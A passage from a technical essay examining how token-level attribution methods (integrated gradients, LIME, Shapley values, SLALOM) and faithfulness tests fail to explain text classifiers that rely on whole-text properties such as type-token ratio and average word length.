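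This need not matter much for average word length. If the network computes each word's length from its embedding with a linear formula and then averages the lengths, and the baseline's computed length is zero, each word scores ℓ/N, where ℓ is the word's length and N is the number of words. In the example sentence, the three-letter words score 0.5 and "on" scores 0.333.

For TTR it matters a great deal, as three small networks show. Let each embedding have one coordinate per type, with 1 for the word's own type and 0 elsewhere, and let the baseline be all zeros. Adding up a type's coordinate over all the words gives the number of copies of that type. The networks work as follows:

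- Network A caps each type's total at 1, adds up the capped totals and divides by N.
- Network B goes through the words in order. For each type, it takes the word's coordinate, subtracts twice the coordinates of all earlier words and replaces negative results with 0. This leaves 1 for the earliest copy of a type and 0 for later copies. It then adds up the results and divides by N.
- Network C subtracts 1 from each type's total and replaces negative results with 0, which gives the number of surplus copies. It divides their sum by N and subtracts the result from 1.

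All three output exactly V/N for every real text of N words. Their IG scores for "a a b" are:

| Network | First "a" | Second "a" | "b" | Output on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 | 1 |

In network A, both copies of "a" raise the output until the halfway point, where their total reaches the cap, and have no effect after that. In network C, the copies have no effect until the halfway point and then lower the output. Each row satisfies completeness. The repeated word has a positive score in A and a negative score in C, and its two copies have different scores in B.

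Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical scores to functionally equivalent networks, and IG does. However, they count two networks as equivalent only if their outputs match on all inputs, including embeddings that belong to no word. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every possible text and still have different IG maps. The maps carry some information about how a network computes the type-token ratio, but a reader would already need to know the network's internals to interpret them.

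### LIME

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the standard LIME program alters and weights its copies of a text. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number s between 1 and d at random, picks s of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. It repeats this 5,000 times by default and gives each copy the weight

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)),

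where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. Copies with few deletions count most. The program then finds the weights β that minimise

Σ π · (y − β₀ − Σ βⱼ zⱼ)²,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here y is the classifier's output on a copy, and zⱼ is 1 if the copy contains distinct word j and 0 if it does not. The scores are the weights βⱼ, one for each type.

In "the cat sat on the mat", deleting "the" removes both occurrences. The remaining words are all different, so the type-token ratio is 1 no matter which other words are deleted. With default settings and a very large number of perturbed copies of the sentence, "the" scores about −0.22 and each other word about +0.04.

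Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values come from the same kind of fit with different weights. Their weights are infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the fitted model to match both. In the example sentence, LIME gives the empty text a weight of 0.0003, against 0.91 for a copy with one type missing. The value of the empty text can reverse the sign of a Shapley value but hardly affects LIME. The scores for the same sentence and the same model, TTR, therefore vary widely:

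| Method | Each "the" | Each other word |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, by deletion | −0.167 | +0.033 |
| Shapley value, empty text = 0 | +0.048 | +0.184 |
| Shapley value, empty text = 1 | −0.118 | +0.018 |
| IG, network A | +0.083 | +0.167 |
| IG, network C | −0.083 | 0 |
| LIME (one score for both copies) | −0.22 | +0.04 |

"The" has the lower score in every row, which would give some support to someone who already suspected that repetition mattered. Only some rows show that repetition lowers the output.

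LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, which helps with TTR. Removing a type that occurs c times changes the ratio from V/N to (V − 1)/(N − c), which raises it if c is greater than N/V, the average number of occurrences per type, and lowers it if c is smaller. In a text with 500 words and 250 types, the average is 2. Removing a word that occurs 30 times raises the TTR by 0.030, removing one that occurs twice changes nothing, and removing one that occurs once lowers it by 0.001. LIME averages over many larger deletions, so its scores will not equal these changes, but the most frequent words should still stand out. Leave-one-out, by contrast, gives all repeated words the same score.

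Another method, Anchors, looks for a small set of words that is enough to keep the classifier's decision, and it removes each occurrence of a word separately. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested Anchors and LIME on a classifier that checks whether a review contains "very" and "good". Anchors included "very" in its explanation when the word occurred four times but not when it occurred five times, although the classifier checks only whether the word is present. LIME's scores do not depend on the number of copies for classifiers like this one.

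LIME also has an arbitrary setting, the bandwidth ν. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the score of the word "came" was negative for ν near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Their proof that the scores converge as the number of copies grows requires far more copies for texts with many distinct words, which is a concern when the true effect of most words on the TTR is about 0.001.

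### Sums, means and distinct counts

Token scores explain some whole-text properties better than others. Sums are the easiest to explain because each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. Text length is a sum in which every word adds 1. If words are deleted and the empty text has length 0, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give every word a score of 1, and the scores add up to the text length, N. This explanation is exact, but the map is uniform, so a reader may conclude that nothing in particular mattered. The threshold model for TTR also produces an almost uniform map, so the map does not identify the property. If the program replaces tokens with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the length never changes and every score is zero.

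Means are harder to attribute because each word's effect depends on all the others. If a model computes average word length exactly, leave-one-out and Shapley values still rank the words by length, but the sign and size of the scores depend on the text and the reference value. A reader who noticed that long words had the highest scores could guess that the model uses average word length.

Mardaoui and Garreau's results for linear classifiers suggest that LIME can also rank words correctly despite this kind of dependence. Their classifiers use word counts rescaled to a fixed total size, so deleting one word changes the values of the rest. When no word dominates the text and the bandwidth is very wide, each LIME score is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution, which preserves the ranking.

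Distinct counts are the hardest, because a word's contribution depends on whether it has occurred elsewhere in the text. Even for V alone, without dividing by N, the methods disagree:

| Method | Score for the number of types, V |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for each copy of a repeated word, 1 for a word that occurs once |
| Shapley value | 1/c for each copy of a word that occurs c times |
| IG | depends on the network |
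| LIME | 1 for each type |

LIME's scores are exact for V, the number of distinct words, because V is a sum over types and LIME scores types instead of occurrences. TTR divides V by the text length, so it is no longer such a sum and the scores are not exact. A reader could sort the scores by word length and recognise that property, but individual words have no repetition value to sort by. The closest substitute is the number of times each word occurs, which a heat map does not display and which varies between texts.

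## Why one score per token is not enough, and how the error grows

The type-token ratio (TTR) and an additive model can have identical Shapley values for "a a b" but give different outputs for every shorter text made from its words. Using the scores to predict the effect of removing words therefore leads to errors. Their size depends on the property being measured, how many words are removed and which ones.

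### Token scores as predictions

Any list of token scores can serve as an additive model, which adds one weight per token to a constant, as in Lundberg and Lee's formula. If a token's score is 0.3, removing it should lower the output by 0.3, and removing two tokens should lower it by the sum of their scores. The scores are then a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the classifier. Leemann and colleagues also read SHAP scores this way. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its predictions match the classifier's outputs on altered texts.

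*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, integrated gradients (IG) and the usual program for estimating Shapley values, approximate the model around the input with a simpler function. They differ in which altered inputs they use and how they penalise errors. The paper also proves that no method can give the best fit for every choice of altered inputs. This helps explain why the methods gave such different scores for TTR. Leave-one-out uses texts with one word missing, while the Shapley value also covers fragments of two or three words, where TTR behaves quite differently.

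In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) argue that Shapley values are not a local approximation, because the values do not depend on how the model behaves close to the input. For text, the disagreement is partly about what "local" means. The Shapley values of a 500-word essay depend only on subsets of that essay's words, but most of those subsets are very unlike the essay.

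One score per token is enough for an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that Shapley values recover those functions, provided that absent inputs are filled in independently of the present ones. They trained such a model on census data, and the values from the standard SHAP program lay almost exactly on the model's true curve.

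### Neither property is additive

Suppose an additive model equaled TTR. A word's weight can depend on its position, so w₂(a) is the weight of "a" in second place.

- The text "a" has a ratio of 1 and "a a" has 1/2, so w₂(a) must be −1/2.
- The text "b" has a ratio of 1 and "b a" also has 1, so w₂(a) must be 0.

No single weight can have both values, so no additive model equals TTR. The same argument works for average word length. The texts "on" and "on on" both average 2 letters per word, so "on" in second place must have a weight of 0. But "cat" averages 3 letters and "cat on" averages 2.5, so the same weight must also be −0.5.

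The contradiction also arises within a single text. In "the cat sat on the mat", adding the second "the" to the first "the" lowers the type-token ratio from 1 to 1/2, while adding it to "cat" leaves the ratio at 1. No single score for the second "the" matches both changes.

Average word length is additive among texts of one fixed length N, because a word with ℓ letters always contributes ℓ/N, but it stops being additive when the length varies. TTR is not additive even at a fixed length. In an additive model, the outputs for "a a" and "b b" must have the same sum as those for "a b" and "b a", since both pairs use each word once in each position. But the TTRs add up to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

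Deleting k words from a text of N words changes its average word length by the sum of the deleted words' leave-one-out scores multiplied by (N − 1)/(N − k). The scores are therefore nearly additive when k is small compared with N. In a 500-word text, their sum understates the size of the change by about 2% for ten deletions and by about half for 250.

TTR has the same scaling error and a second error that no scaling can correct. Take a text of 500 words in which each of 250 types occurs twice. Every word has the same leave-one-out score, about −0.001, so deleting any ten words should raise the ratio from 0.500 to 0.510. The ratio rises to 250/490, or 0.510, if the ten words belong to ten different types, but stays at 0.500 (245/490) if they are both copies of five types. Ten random deletions would include both copies of some type less than one time in ten, so a test based on random deletions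 would seldom reveal this second error.

The error is easy to see when many words are removed. Suppose we replace each removed word with a placeholder that does not count as a type, so that N stays at 500. Each word then has a Shapley value of half a type. If we remove a random half of the words, the scores of the remaining words add up to 125 types, but about 188 types remain, because a type disappears only when both of its copies are removed. The errors for the individual types all go in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling.

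### How Shapley values share out interactions

An interaction is the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for. Bordt and von Luxburg write the model's output as a sum of such terms, one for each group S of inputs:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all subsets L of S,

where v(L) is the output when only the inputs in L are present. For the TTR of "a a b", with the empty text at 0, the terms are:

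| Group | Calculation | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Both copies of "a" | 1/2 − 1 − 1 | −3/2 |
| One "a" and "b" | 1 − 1 − 1 | −1 |
| All three words | 2/3 − (1/2 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 1) | 7/6 |

The Shapley value divides each term equally among the members of its group. Each "a" gets all of its own term, half of each pair it belongs to and a third of the last term:

1 − 3/4 − 1/2 + 7/18 = 5/36.

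This matches the score from averaging over orders. The effect of repetition is −3/2, the largest term in the table in absolute value, but both copies of "a" end up with small positive scores.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that, because of this equal division, an input that takes part in several interactions can score zero if the interactions differ in sign. They also note that you can't tell from the scores whether a model consists of separate effects or complicated interactions. A heat map for a model that uses TTR therefore looks like one for a model that adds up word weights.

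### Can a transformer be additive at all?

The proofs above concern two properties. Leemann and colleagues prove a more general result, that their simplified transformer cannot represent any additive model except one that is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses texts that repeat one token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Attention then averages identical values, as in the TTR construction without its start token, so every layer produces the same result for any number of copies. In an additive model, each additional "perfect" would add the token's weight to the output.

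The simplified version leaves out position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position. With them, a network could in principle distinguish one copy from two. Leemann and colleagues argue in an appendix that the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than the feed-forward part of a BERT-sized network could memorise.

A compulsory start token is a more serious gap. The appendix treats BERT's start token as an ordinary token, but the proof needs texts in which every token is the same, and BERT never receives such a text. With a start token in front of n words, a head that attends equally to every token gives the start token an attention weight of 1/(n + 1). Another head can average the word weights in the same way, counting the start token as 0. Dividing this average by 1/(n + 1) gives the sum of the word weights, which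 is an additive model. The objection about memorising does not apply here, because the network only has to divide one number by another, although the division gets harder as texts get longer, as it does for CountAttend. The theorem therefore does not show that BERT, as used in practice, cannot be additive.

The experiments do include start tokens and position embeddings. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". They drew each label at random so that its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, equalled the sum of the word weights. After training, they tested the networks on repetitions of "perfect", for which the correct log odds are 1.5 for one occurrence, 3.0 for two and 4.5 for three. Simple fully connected networks matched these values fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT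 (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often the word occurred, and adding layers did not help.

The SHAP explanations were wrong as well. Each "perfect" should have scored 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Here the scores reflected what the networks had learned, which was not the additive rule in the data.

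The training data may have encouraged the networks to learn an average instead of a sum. Text lengths came from a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 words and a maximum of 30, so more than 98% of the texts had between 9 and 21 words. Over that range, 15 times the average weight approximates the sum reasonably well, so training would do little to correct a network that had learned the average. The experiment is good evidence that transformers tend to learn averages, but weaker evidence that they cannot learn sums.

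### A value and an importance for each token

If transformers tend to compute weighted averages, a weighted average may be a better surrogate than a sum. Leemann and colleagues propose one called SLALOM, which gives each token t two scores, a value v(t) and an importance s(t). The predicted log odds are

F = Σ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ)).

A token's value is the output for that token alone. Its importance determines how much it counts relative to other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

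A four-layer BERT shows why SLALOM can work better than an additive model. The network's output was 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", so an additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of 0 in the second position. The output for "worst" was −2.6, so the additive model also predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". The network's actual output was 0.0. SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05, the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

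SLALOM can represent average word length exactly. If every word has the same importance and its value is its number of letters, then F is the average word length of any text. SLALOM avoids the scaling error of additive scores because its weights αᵢ adjust to the number of words left.

SLALOM cannot represent TTR. A one-word text has a ratio of 1, so every word must have a value of 1. SLALOM's output is a weighted average of these values, so it would predict a ratio of 1 for every text, whatever the importances. It also cannot detect duplication in general. Repeating "the cat sat on the mat" halves the TTR but leaves SLALOM's output unchanged for any choice of scores. If SLALOM were fitted only to small changes in one text, its values would not all have to be 1 and it could predict some of those changes, but it still could not represent whether another copy of a word is present.

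Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from texts given to real classifiers and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change. The version of SLALOM they designed for fidelity had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. The second score may not account for all of this improvement. They fitted that version to texts with up to five tokens missing, which resemble the test texts, while LIME and SHAP also have to fit texts with most of their words missing. An additive model fitted to the same small deletions would be a fairer comparison.

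Additive scores also do well when only their order matters. An insertion test adds the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the prediction approaches its original value, while a deletion test removes them first and measures how quickly the prediction falls. Leemann and colleagues combined SLALOM's two scores into one and compared the result with SHAP on film reviews from IMDB. Averaged over three models, both had 0.032 for insertion, where lower is better. For deletion, where higher is better, SLALOM had 0.866 and SHAP 0.868. On Yelp reviews, SHAP did better at deletion, with 0.854 against 0.801 for the better version of SLALOM.

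So additive scores can find the influential words in a review even when they predict the size of a change badly. This helps little with type-token ratio, where the goal is not to find the most influential word.

### How the error grows with the number of features

The errors so far come from particular methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the best possible scores could do. One of its test functions is a product of d features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output is 1 only if all d features are present, so removing one or more of them lowers it by exactly 1. With additive scores, the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores. The total deletion error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual drops over all 2^d sets of features that could be removed.

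With two features, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Giving each feature a score of 1 correctly predicts the single removals but predicts a fall of 2 for the pair. Scores of 1/2 are correct for the pair but predict a fall of only 1/2 for each single removal. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no other scores make it smaller.

Counting types leads to the same problem in reverse. If a word occurs d times and the text starts with none of the copies, adding one or more of them raises the number of types by exactly 1. The best additive scores for the copies therefore have the same total error as the best additive scores for a product of d features.

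You and colleagues prove that the solution of a certain optimisation problem is a lower bound on the total error. They solved the problem by computer for 2 to 20 features and fitted the curve

−1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665d)

to the results. They state as a conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20.

For a product, all the features play the same role, so some best solution gives them equal scores. For an even d, a score of 2/d is best, and the total error is the number of ways to choose d/2 features out of d, minus 1. This error grows exponentially, but more slowly than the number of sets, which doubles with each added feature. The table gives exact values from this calculation. Its last column instead uses the scores that minimize the largest single error, which is then (d − 1)/(d + 1).

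| Features or copies, d | Sets | Smallest total error | Average per set | Smallest possible worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Only the total error grows exponentially. Beyond four features, the average error per set falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The average is low because most sets contain about half the features, and the best scores fit those sets well. With 20 features, each score is 0.1. Removing ten features lowers the output by 1, as the scores predict. Removing one feature or all 20 also lowers it by 1, but the scores predict drops of 0.1 and 2. Unlike the average, the worst error keeps growing towards 1, the full range of the output.

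You and colleagues also consider insertion, which starts with no features and adds them. A product is easy here, because scores of zero are wrong only when all the features are present. They therefore use a sum of two overlapping products. They divide the features into three equal parts, with the first two parts in one product and the last two in the other. Again they prove a lower bound, compute it for up to 20 features and conjecture exponential growth. The fitted curve,

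4.778 + exp(1.332 + 0.198d),

gives a total of about 200 for 20 features, or 0.0002 per set.

This average is so small because the output is 0 for nearly every set. With 18 features, an explanation whose scores are all zero has a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set. An explanation can therefore have a very low average error and contain no information.

Scores for groups of features avoid these errors. You et al. prove that if a function is a sum of m products, m groups are enough to bring both the insertion and deletion errors to zero. For example, a product of 20 features needs one group containing all 20.

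They use this result to build Sum-of-Parts, a model that selects up to 20 groups of tokens or image patches, runs an existing network on each group and adds up the weighted results. Each group contains a fifth of the input. The group scores are exact by design, but they describe the new model, not the original network. The new model is also less accurate. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, its error rate was 36.6%, against 31.8% for the BERT model inside it. Classifiers that use TTR pose a further problem, because a fifth of a text usually has a higher ratio than the whole.

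TTR also needs very many groups. In the theorem, a group contributes only when all its members are present, but a type counts when at least one copy is present. For a word that occurs twice, exact scores require three groups: each copy alone with a score of 1, and the pair with a score of −1. A word that occurs c times requires 2^c − 1 groups, which is more than a billion for 30 occurrences. A different rule can require far fewer scores. LIME, for example, gives each type one score, and these scores are exact for the number of types.

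### What a reader can infer from the scores

Scores with large errors may not even show whether the output would rise or fall if an input changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP and IG do not guarantee this in general.

Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and IG, that have two properties. One is completeness, which fixes the total of the scores. The other is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would have by itself. They prove that if the model could be any of a sufficiently varied set of functions, no rule for inferring its local behaviour from the scores has a better guarantee than random guessing. For example, if a rule recognises every rising model with a probability of at least 70%, there are falling models that it mistakes for rising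 ones at least 70% of the time.

The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur together with any score. SHAP and IG scores depend partly on the model's outputs far from the input, near the baseline. Changing the model there can give the score any desired value without changing the model near the input. Similarly, the sign of the Shapley value for "a" in "a a b" depended on the value of the empty text.

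The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP misleads for most classifiers. It also assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. They ran their experiments on tabular data and images, not text, and trained ten networks on each dataset. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing at identifying whether the output was sensitive to an input and which way to change that input. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to random on images.

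The functions in the proof of Bilodeau et al. are simple, with only a few straight pieces. You et al. are therefore not quite accurate in describing this as a result about highly complex models, in contrast to their own simple products. The result requires a varied set of models that the reader cannot rule out.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats an explanation as informative if it rules out functions that the prediction alone did not. Under weak assumptions about the model, common explanations rule out nothing further, but they become informative if the reader can assume that the model is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only simple functions have useful local explanations for every input.

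If a reader already knows that a classifier uses either type-token ratio or a few topic words, token scores might well be enough to tell which. Without that knowledge, the reader could explain the same scores by many other models.

### Depth or interactions?

It would be natural to blame these errors on the depth of modern networks. Leemann and colleagues provide a direct comparison, because they trained networks of different depths on the ten-word data and fitted an additive model with one weight per word to each. The mean squared errors, in log odds, were:

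| Layers | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Networks with 12 layers had larger errors than networks with one, but the error did not rise steadily with depth. The uncertainty for the 12-layer BERT was about 0.13. In all three cases, the one-layer error was more than half the 12-layer error. SLALOM had a smaller error than the additive model at every depth.

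A model can have strong interactions without any layers. Bordt and von Luxburg calculated the average size of the interacting groups in several kinds of classifier, giving larger interactions more weight. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input to the most common class among the most similar training examples, showed very high degrees of interaction, although it tended to be less accurate than an additive model. A deep network also need not have more interactions than a shallow one. A 12-layer transformer could compute average word length in one layer and leave the result unchanged in the other 11.

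The interactions a model has learned therefore matter more than its depth, but their order (the number of inputs involved) is not a reliable measure of the error. Average word length, for example, has an interaction for every group of words if deleting words shortens the text and the empty text has the value 0. The absolute size of each interaction is the group's average word length. A 500-word text thus has an interaction of order 500, but leave-one-out scores still predict the effect of ten deletions to within about 2%, because the interactions nearly cancel for small edits.

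With TTR, the interactions between copies of a word do not cancel in this way. They cause errors whenever someone removes several copies together, even if the text length stays fixed. The error thus depends on how strongly the changed words interact in the model's output.

A model with strong interactions can still be easy to explain by other means. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour decision by showing the training examples behind it. Similarly, if "the" occurs 30 times in a text, the TTR involves interactions among all 30 copies, but the formula V/N still describes the TTR completely.

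## What faithfulness means, and what the usual tests measure

A heat map for a classifier that uses type-token ratio (TTR) does not show the formula V/N. Whether that makes the heat map wrong depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it is true to the model, and they have standard tests for this. A heat map can pass these tests and still give readers a false idea of how the classifier works.

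### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the explanations that highlight content words, even though none of the highlights reflected how the classifier worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness.

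They also identify assumptions behind the existing tests. One is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Heat maps depend on this assumption, but it doesn't hold for TTR. Another is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, integrated gradients (IG) is unfaithful, because it gives different scores for networks A, B and C, which compute the same TTR for every real text. One could just as well reject the assumption, because the three networks calculate the ratio differently.

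Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They therefore call for judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the input. A method that fails on a type-token ratio classifier could still be faithful enough for film reviews.

### Three readings of faithfulness

An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and token scores do not specify one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make this point about both token scores and selections of important words. Such a selection could contain the words that the decision depends on, or the words that would be enough to produce it. The paper rewrites eight published tests in a common form and shows that three of the best known can rank the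 same two explanations in opposite orders.

Many tests treat token scores as an additive surrogate that predicts the effect of removing tokens. A test called infidelity, applied to removals, measures the average squared error of these predictions. If φᵢ is the score of token i, s the classifier's score for the class it chose and D a set of removed tokens, then

infidelity = average over D of (Σ φᵢ − [s(text) − s(text without D)])², with Σ taken over the tokens in D.

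Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call this kind of accuracy "agreement" in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They also require validity, which means the model must have seen such altered inputs in training.

A stricter reading of faithfulness requires the explanation to name the quantity the model computes. Madsen and colleagues include something like this under "semantic faithfulness", which requires the human description of an internal variable to match what the variable encodes. Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The label is incomplete, even if the scores correctly predict the effect of changing the variable.

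One can also judge an explanation by whether it lets a reader predict the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version in which people see an input and its explanation and guess the model's decision. Schoenegger and colleagues ran a user study of this kind with detectors of machine-written text. Predicting the model's behaviour on new texts is harder. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) started from a single SHAP explanation of a film review, in which "memorable" scored 0.48. They tested the obvious generalisation that words at least as positive also score at least 0.48, and it held for only 3.1% of those words. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to lower the threshold to −0.01. They tested predictions of scores rather than decisions, but a reader who generalises from one heat map takes the same risk.

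### A classifier that detects repetition

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 ("repetitive") if a text's TTR is below 0.9 and 0 ("varied") otherwise.

| Text | TTR | Label |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 0.833 | repetitive |
| cat sat on the mat | 1 | varied |
| the sat on the mat | 0.8 | repetitive |
| a dog saw the cow | 1 | varied |
| a dog saw a cow | 0.8 | repetitive |

Leave-one-out gives each "the" in "the cat sat on the mat" a score of 1, because deleting either copy changes the label. It gives every other word a score of 0. All six scores correctly predict whether removing that word alone changes the label.

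A reader who concludes from them that "the" is the cue will be wrong about "a dog saw the cow", which contains "the" but is varied, and about "a dog saw a cow", which is repetitive without it. A more careful reader might conclude that the cue is two copies of "the". That reader would be right about the first sentence but still wrong about the second. They would also be wrong about "the cat sat quietly on the mat near my old dog", which has two copies of "the" but a TTR of 10/11, or about 0.91.

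Deleting more words from the original sentence would not help. Every fragment with both copies of "the" has at most six words and exactly one repeat, so its TTR is at most 5/6 and it counts as repetitive. Every other fragment counts as varied, if we treat the empty text as varied. So the classifier gives the same output on all 64 fragments as a different classifier that only checks for two copies of "the".

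The two classifiers therefore have the same Shapley values for this sentence, 1/2 for each "the" and 0 for the other words. Apart from LIME's small penalty on large weights, they also have the same LIME scores, 1 for "the" and 0 for the rest. Without that penalty, LIME's surrogate has perfect fidelity because it reproduces the classifier's output on every altered copy of the sentence. It does this even though it does not use a ratio.

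### Deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual tests also remove words. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) uses the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored words first until 20% of the text is gone. In "the cat sat on the mat", that is about one word. The first deletion removes a "the" and the output drops from 1 to 0, so the explanation passes.

Two related tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations. If R is the set of words that the explanation selects as important, then

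comprehensiveness = s(text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(text) − s(R alone).

A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because the classifier needed the selected words, and low on sufficiency, because those words are enough by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues offered both tests as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the tests as widely adopted, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version that counts label changes.

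Selecting both copies of "the" gives the best possible score on both tests. Removing them leaves "cat sat on mat", which is varied, so comprehensiveness is 1. Keeping only them leaves "the the", which has a TTR of 0.5, so the label stays the same and sufficiency is 0. Selecting only one "the" still gives a comprehensiveness of 1, but it raises sufficiency from 0 to 1, the worst possible score, because a one-word text is never repetitive.

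### How the tests change the property

Longer texts cause a different problem, because removing words changes the TTR whichever words they are. Take a text of 500 words in which each of 250 types occurs twice:

| Change to the text | Words left | TTR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.50 |
| Delete ten random words | 490 | 0.51 |
| Delete a random half | 250 | 0.75 |
| Keep ten random words, delete the rest | 10 | 0.99 |
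| Keep ten random words, replace the rest with one placeholder | 500 | 0.02 |

The last row assumes that the classifier treats the placeholder as one more word.

Suppose a classifier for texts of this length calls them repetitive below a TTR of 0.6. Deleting any ten words leaves the ratio at 0.51 or less, so comprehensiveness is zero for every ten-word explanation. But deleting a random half of the text raises the ratio above 0.6, so an explanation that selects 250 words at random gets a perfect score.

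The sufficiency test is no better. Ten random words have a TTR near 1, so most explanations of a "repetitive" label fail. A ten-word selection passes only if it contains both copies of five types, and any five types will do. For a "varied" label, almost any ten different words preserve the label, so nearly every explanation passes. If the researcher replaces words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the remaining text, placeholders included, becomes extremely repetitive and the results reverse. The outcome depends on the label and the method of removal, and hardly at all on the quality of the explanation. Translation researchers have used the sufficiency test too.

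The tests suit average word length better. If a 500-word text averages 4.5 letters per word and the explanation selects ten words of twelve letters, deleting them lowers the average to about 4.35 and keeping only them raises it to 12, so both changes are in the right direction. But a classifier whose score rises with word length will score the ten words higher than the full text. Sufficiency is then negative, which would mean the words are more than enough to support the prediction.

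A ten-word text of scattered long words is also unlike anything in the training data, and so is an essay with half its words missing. Madsen and colleagues list this mismatch as a failure of validity. They trained their language model, Steerling-8B, on partly masked text so that a missing token would be a familiar input. Similar training could make a TTR classifier respond reliably to placeholders, but the token scores would then depend on how it had learned to count them.

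The way a test removes words also affects which explanations score well. Pham and colleagues compared ordinary leave-one-out, which deletes each word, with a variant that replaces each word with BERT's suggestions. On film reviews, leave-one-out scored better when the test deleted words, with an average output of 0.424 against 0.473, where lower is better. The variant scored better when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions, with 0.492 against 0.507. In each test, the better score went to the method that altered texts in the same way as the test. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

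One remedy is to delete the highest-scored words from every training text, train a new classifier on the shortened texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar, and measure how much accuracy falls. Pham and colleagues used this test and found leave-one-out as good as the variant or slightly better. But retraining has a weakness for whole-text properties. If translations have lower TTRs than originals, they probably still will after every text has lost a tenth of its words, so the new classifier could use the ratio again. Accuracy would then barely fall, whichever words the researchers deleted.

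Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that, even without retraining, removal tests share leave-one-out's weakness with redundant words.

### Tests with a known answer

To avoid these problems, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, check that the classifier uses it and then see whether the explanations find it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted special tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest case, one token determined the label. In a harder case, a token affected the label only if another token was present, and in another, the order of two tokens mattered. Classifiers trained on the altered data were almost 100% accurate on new texts with the tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data were at chance, so the first group must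 have been using the tokens.

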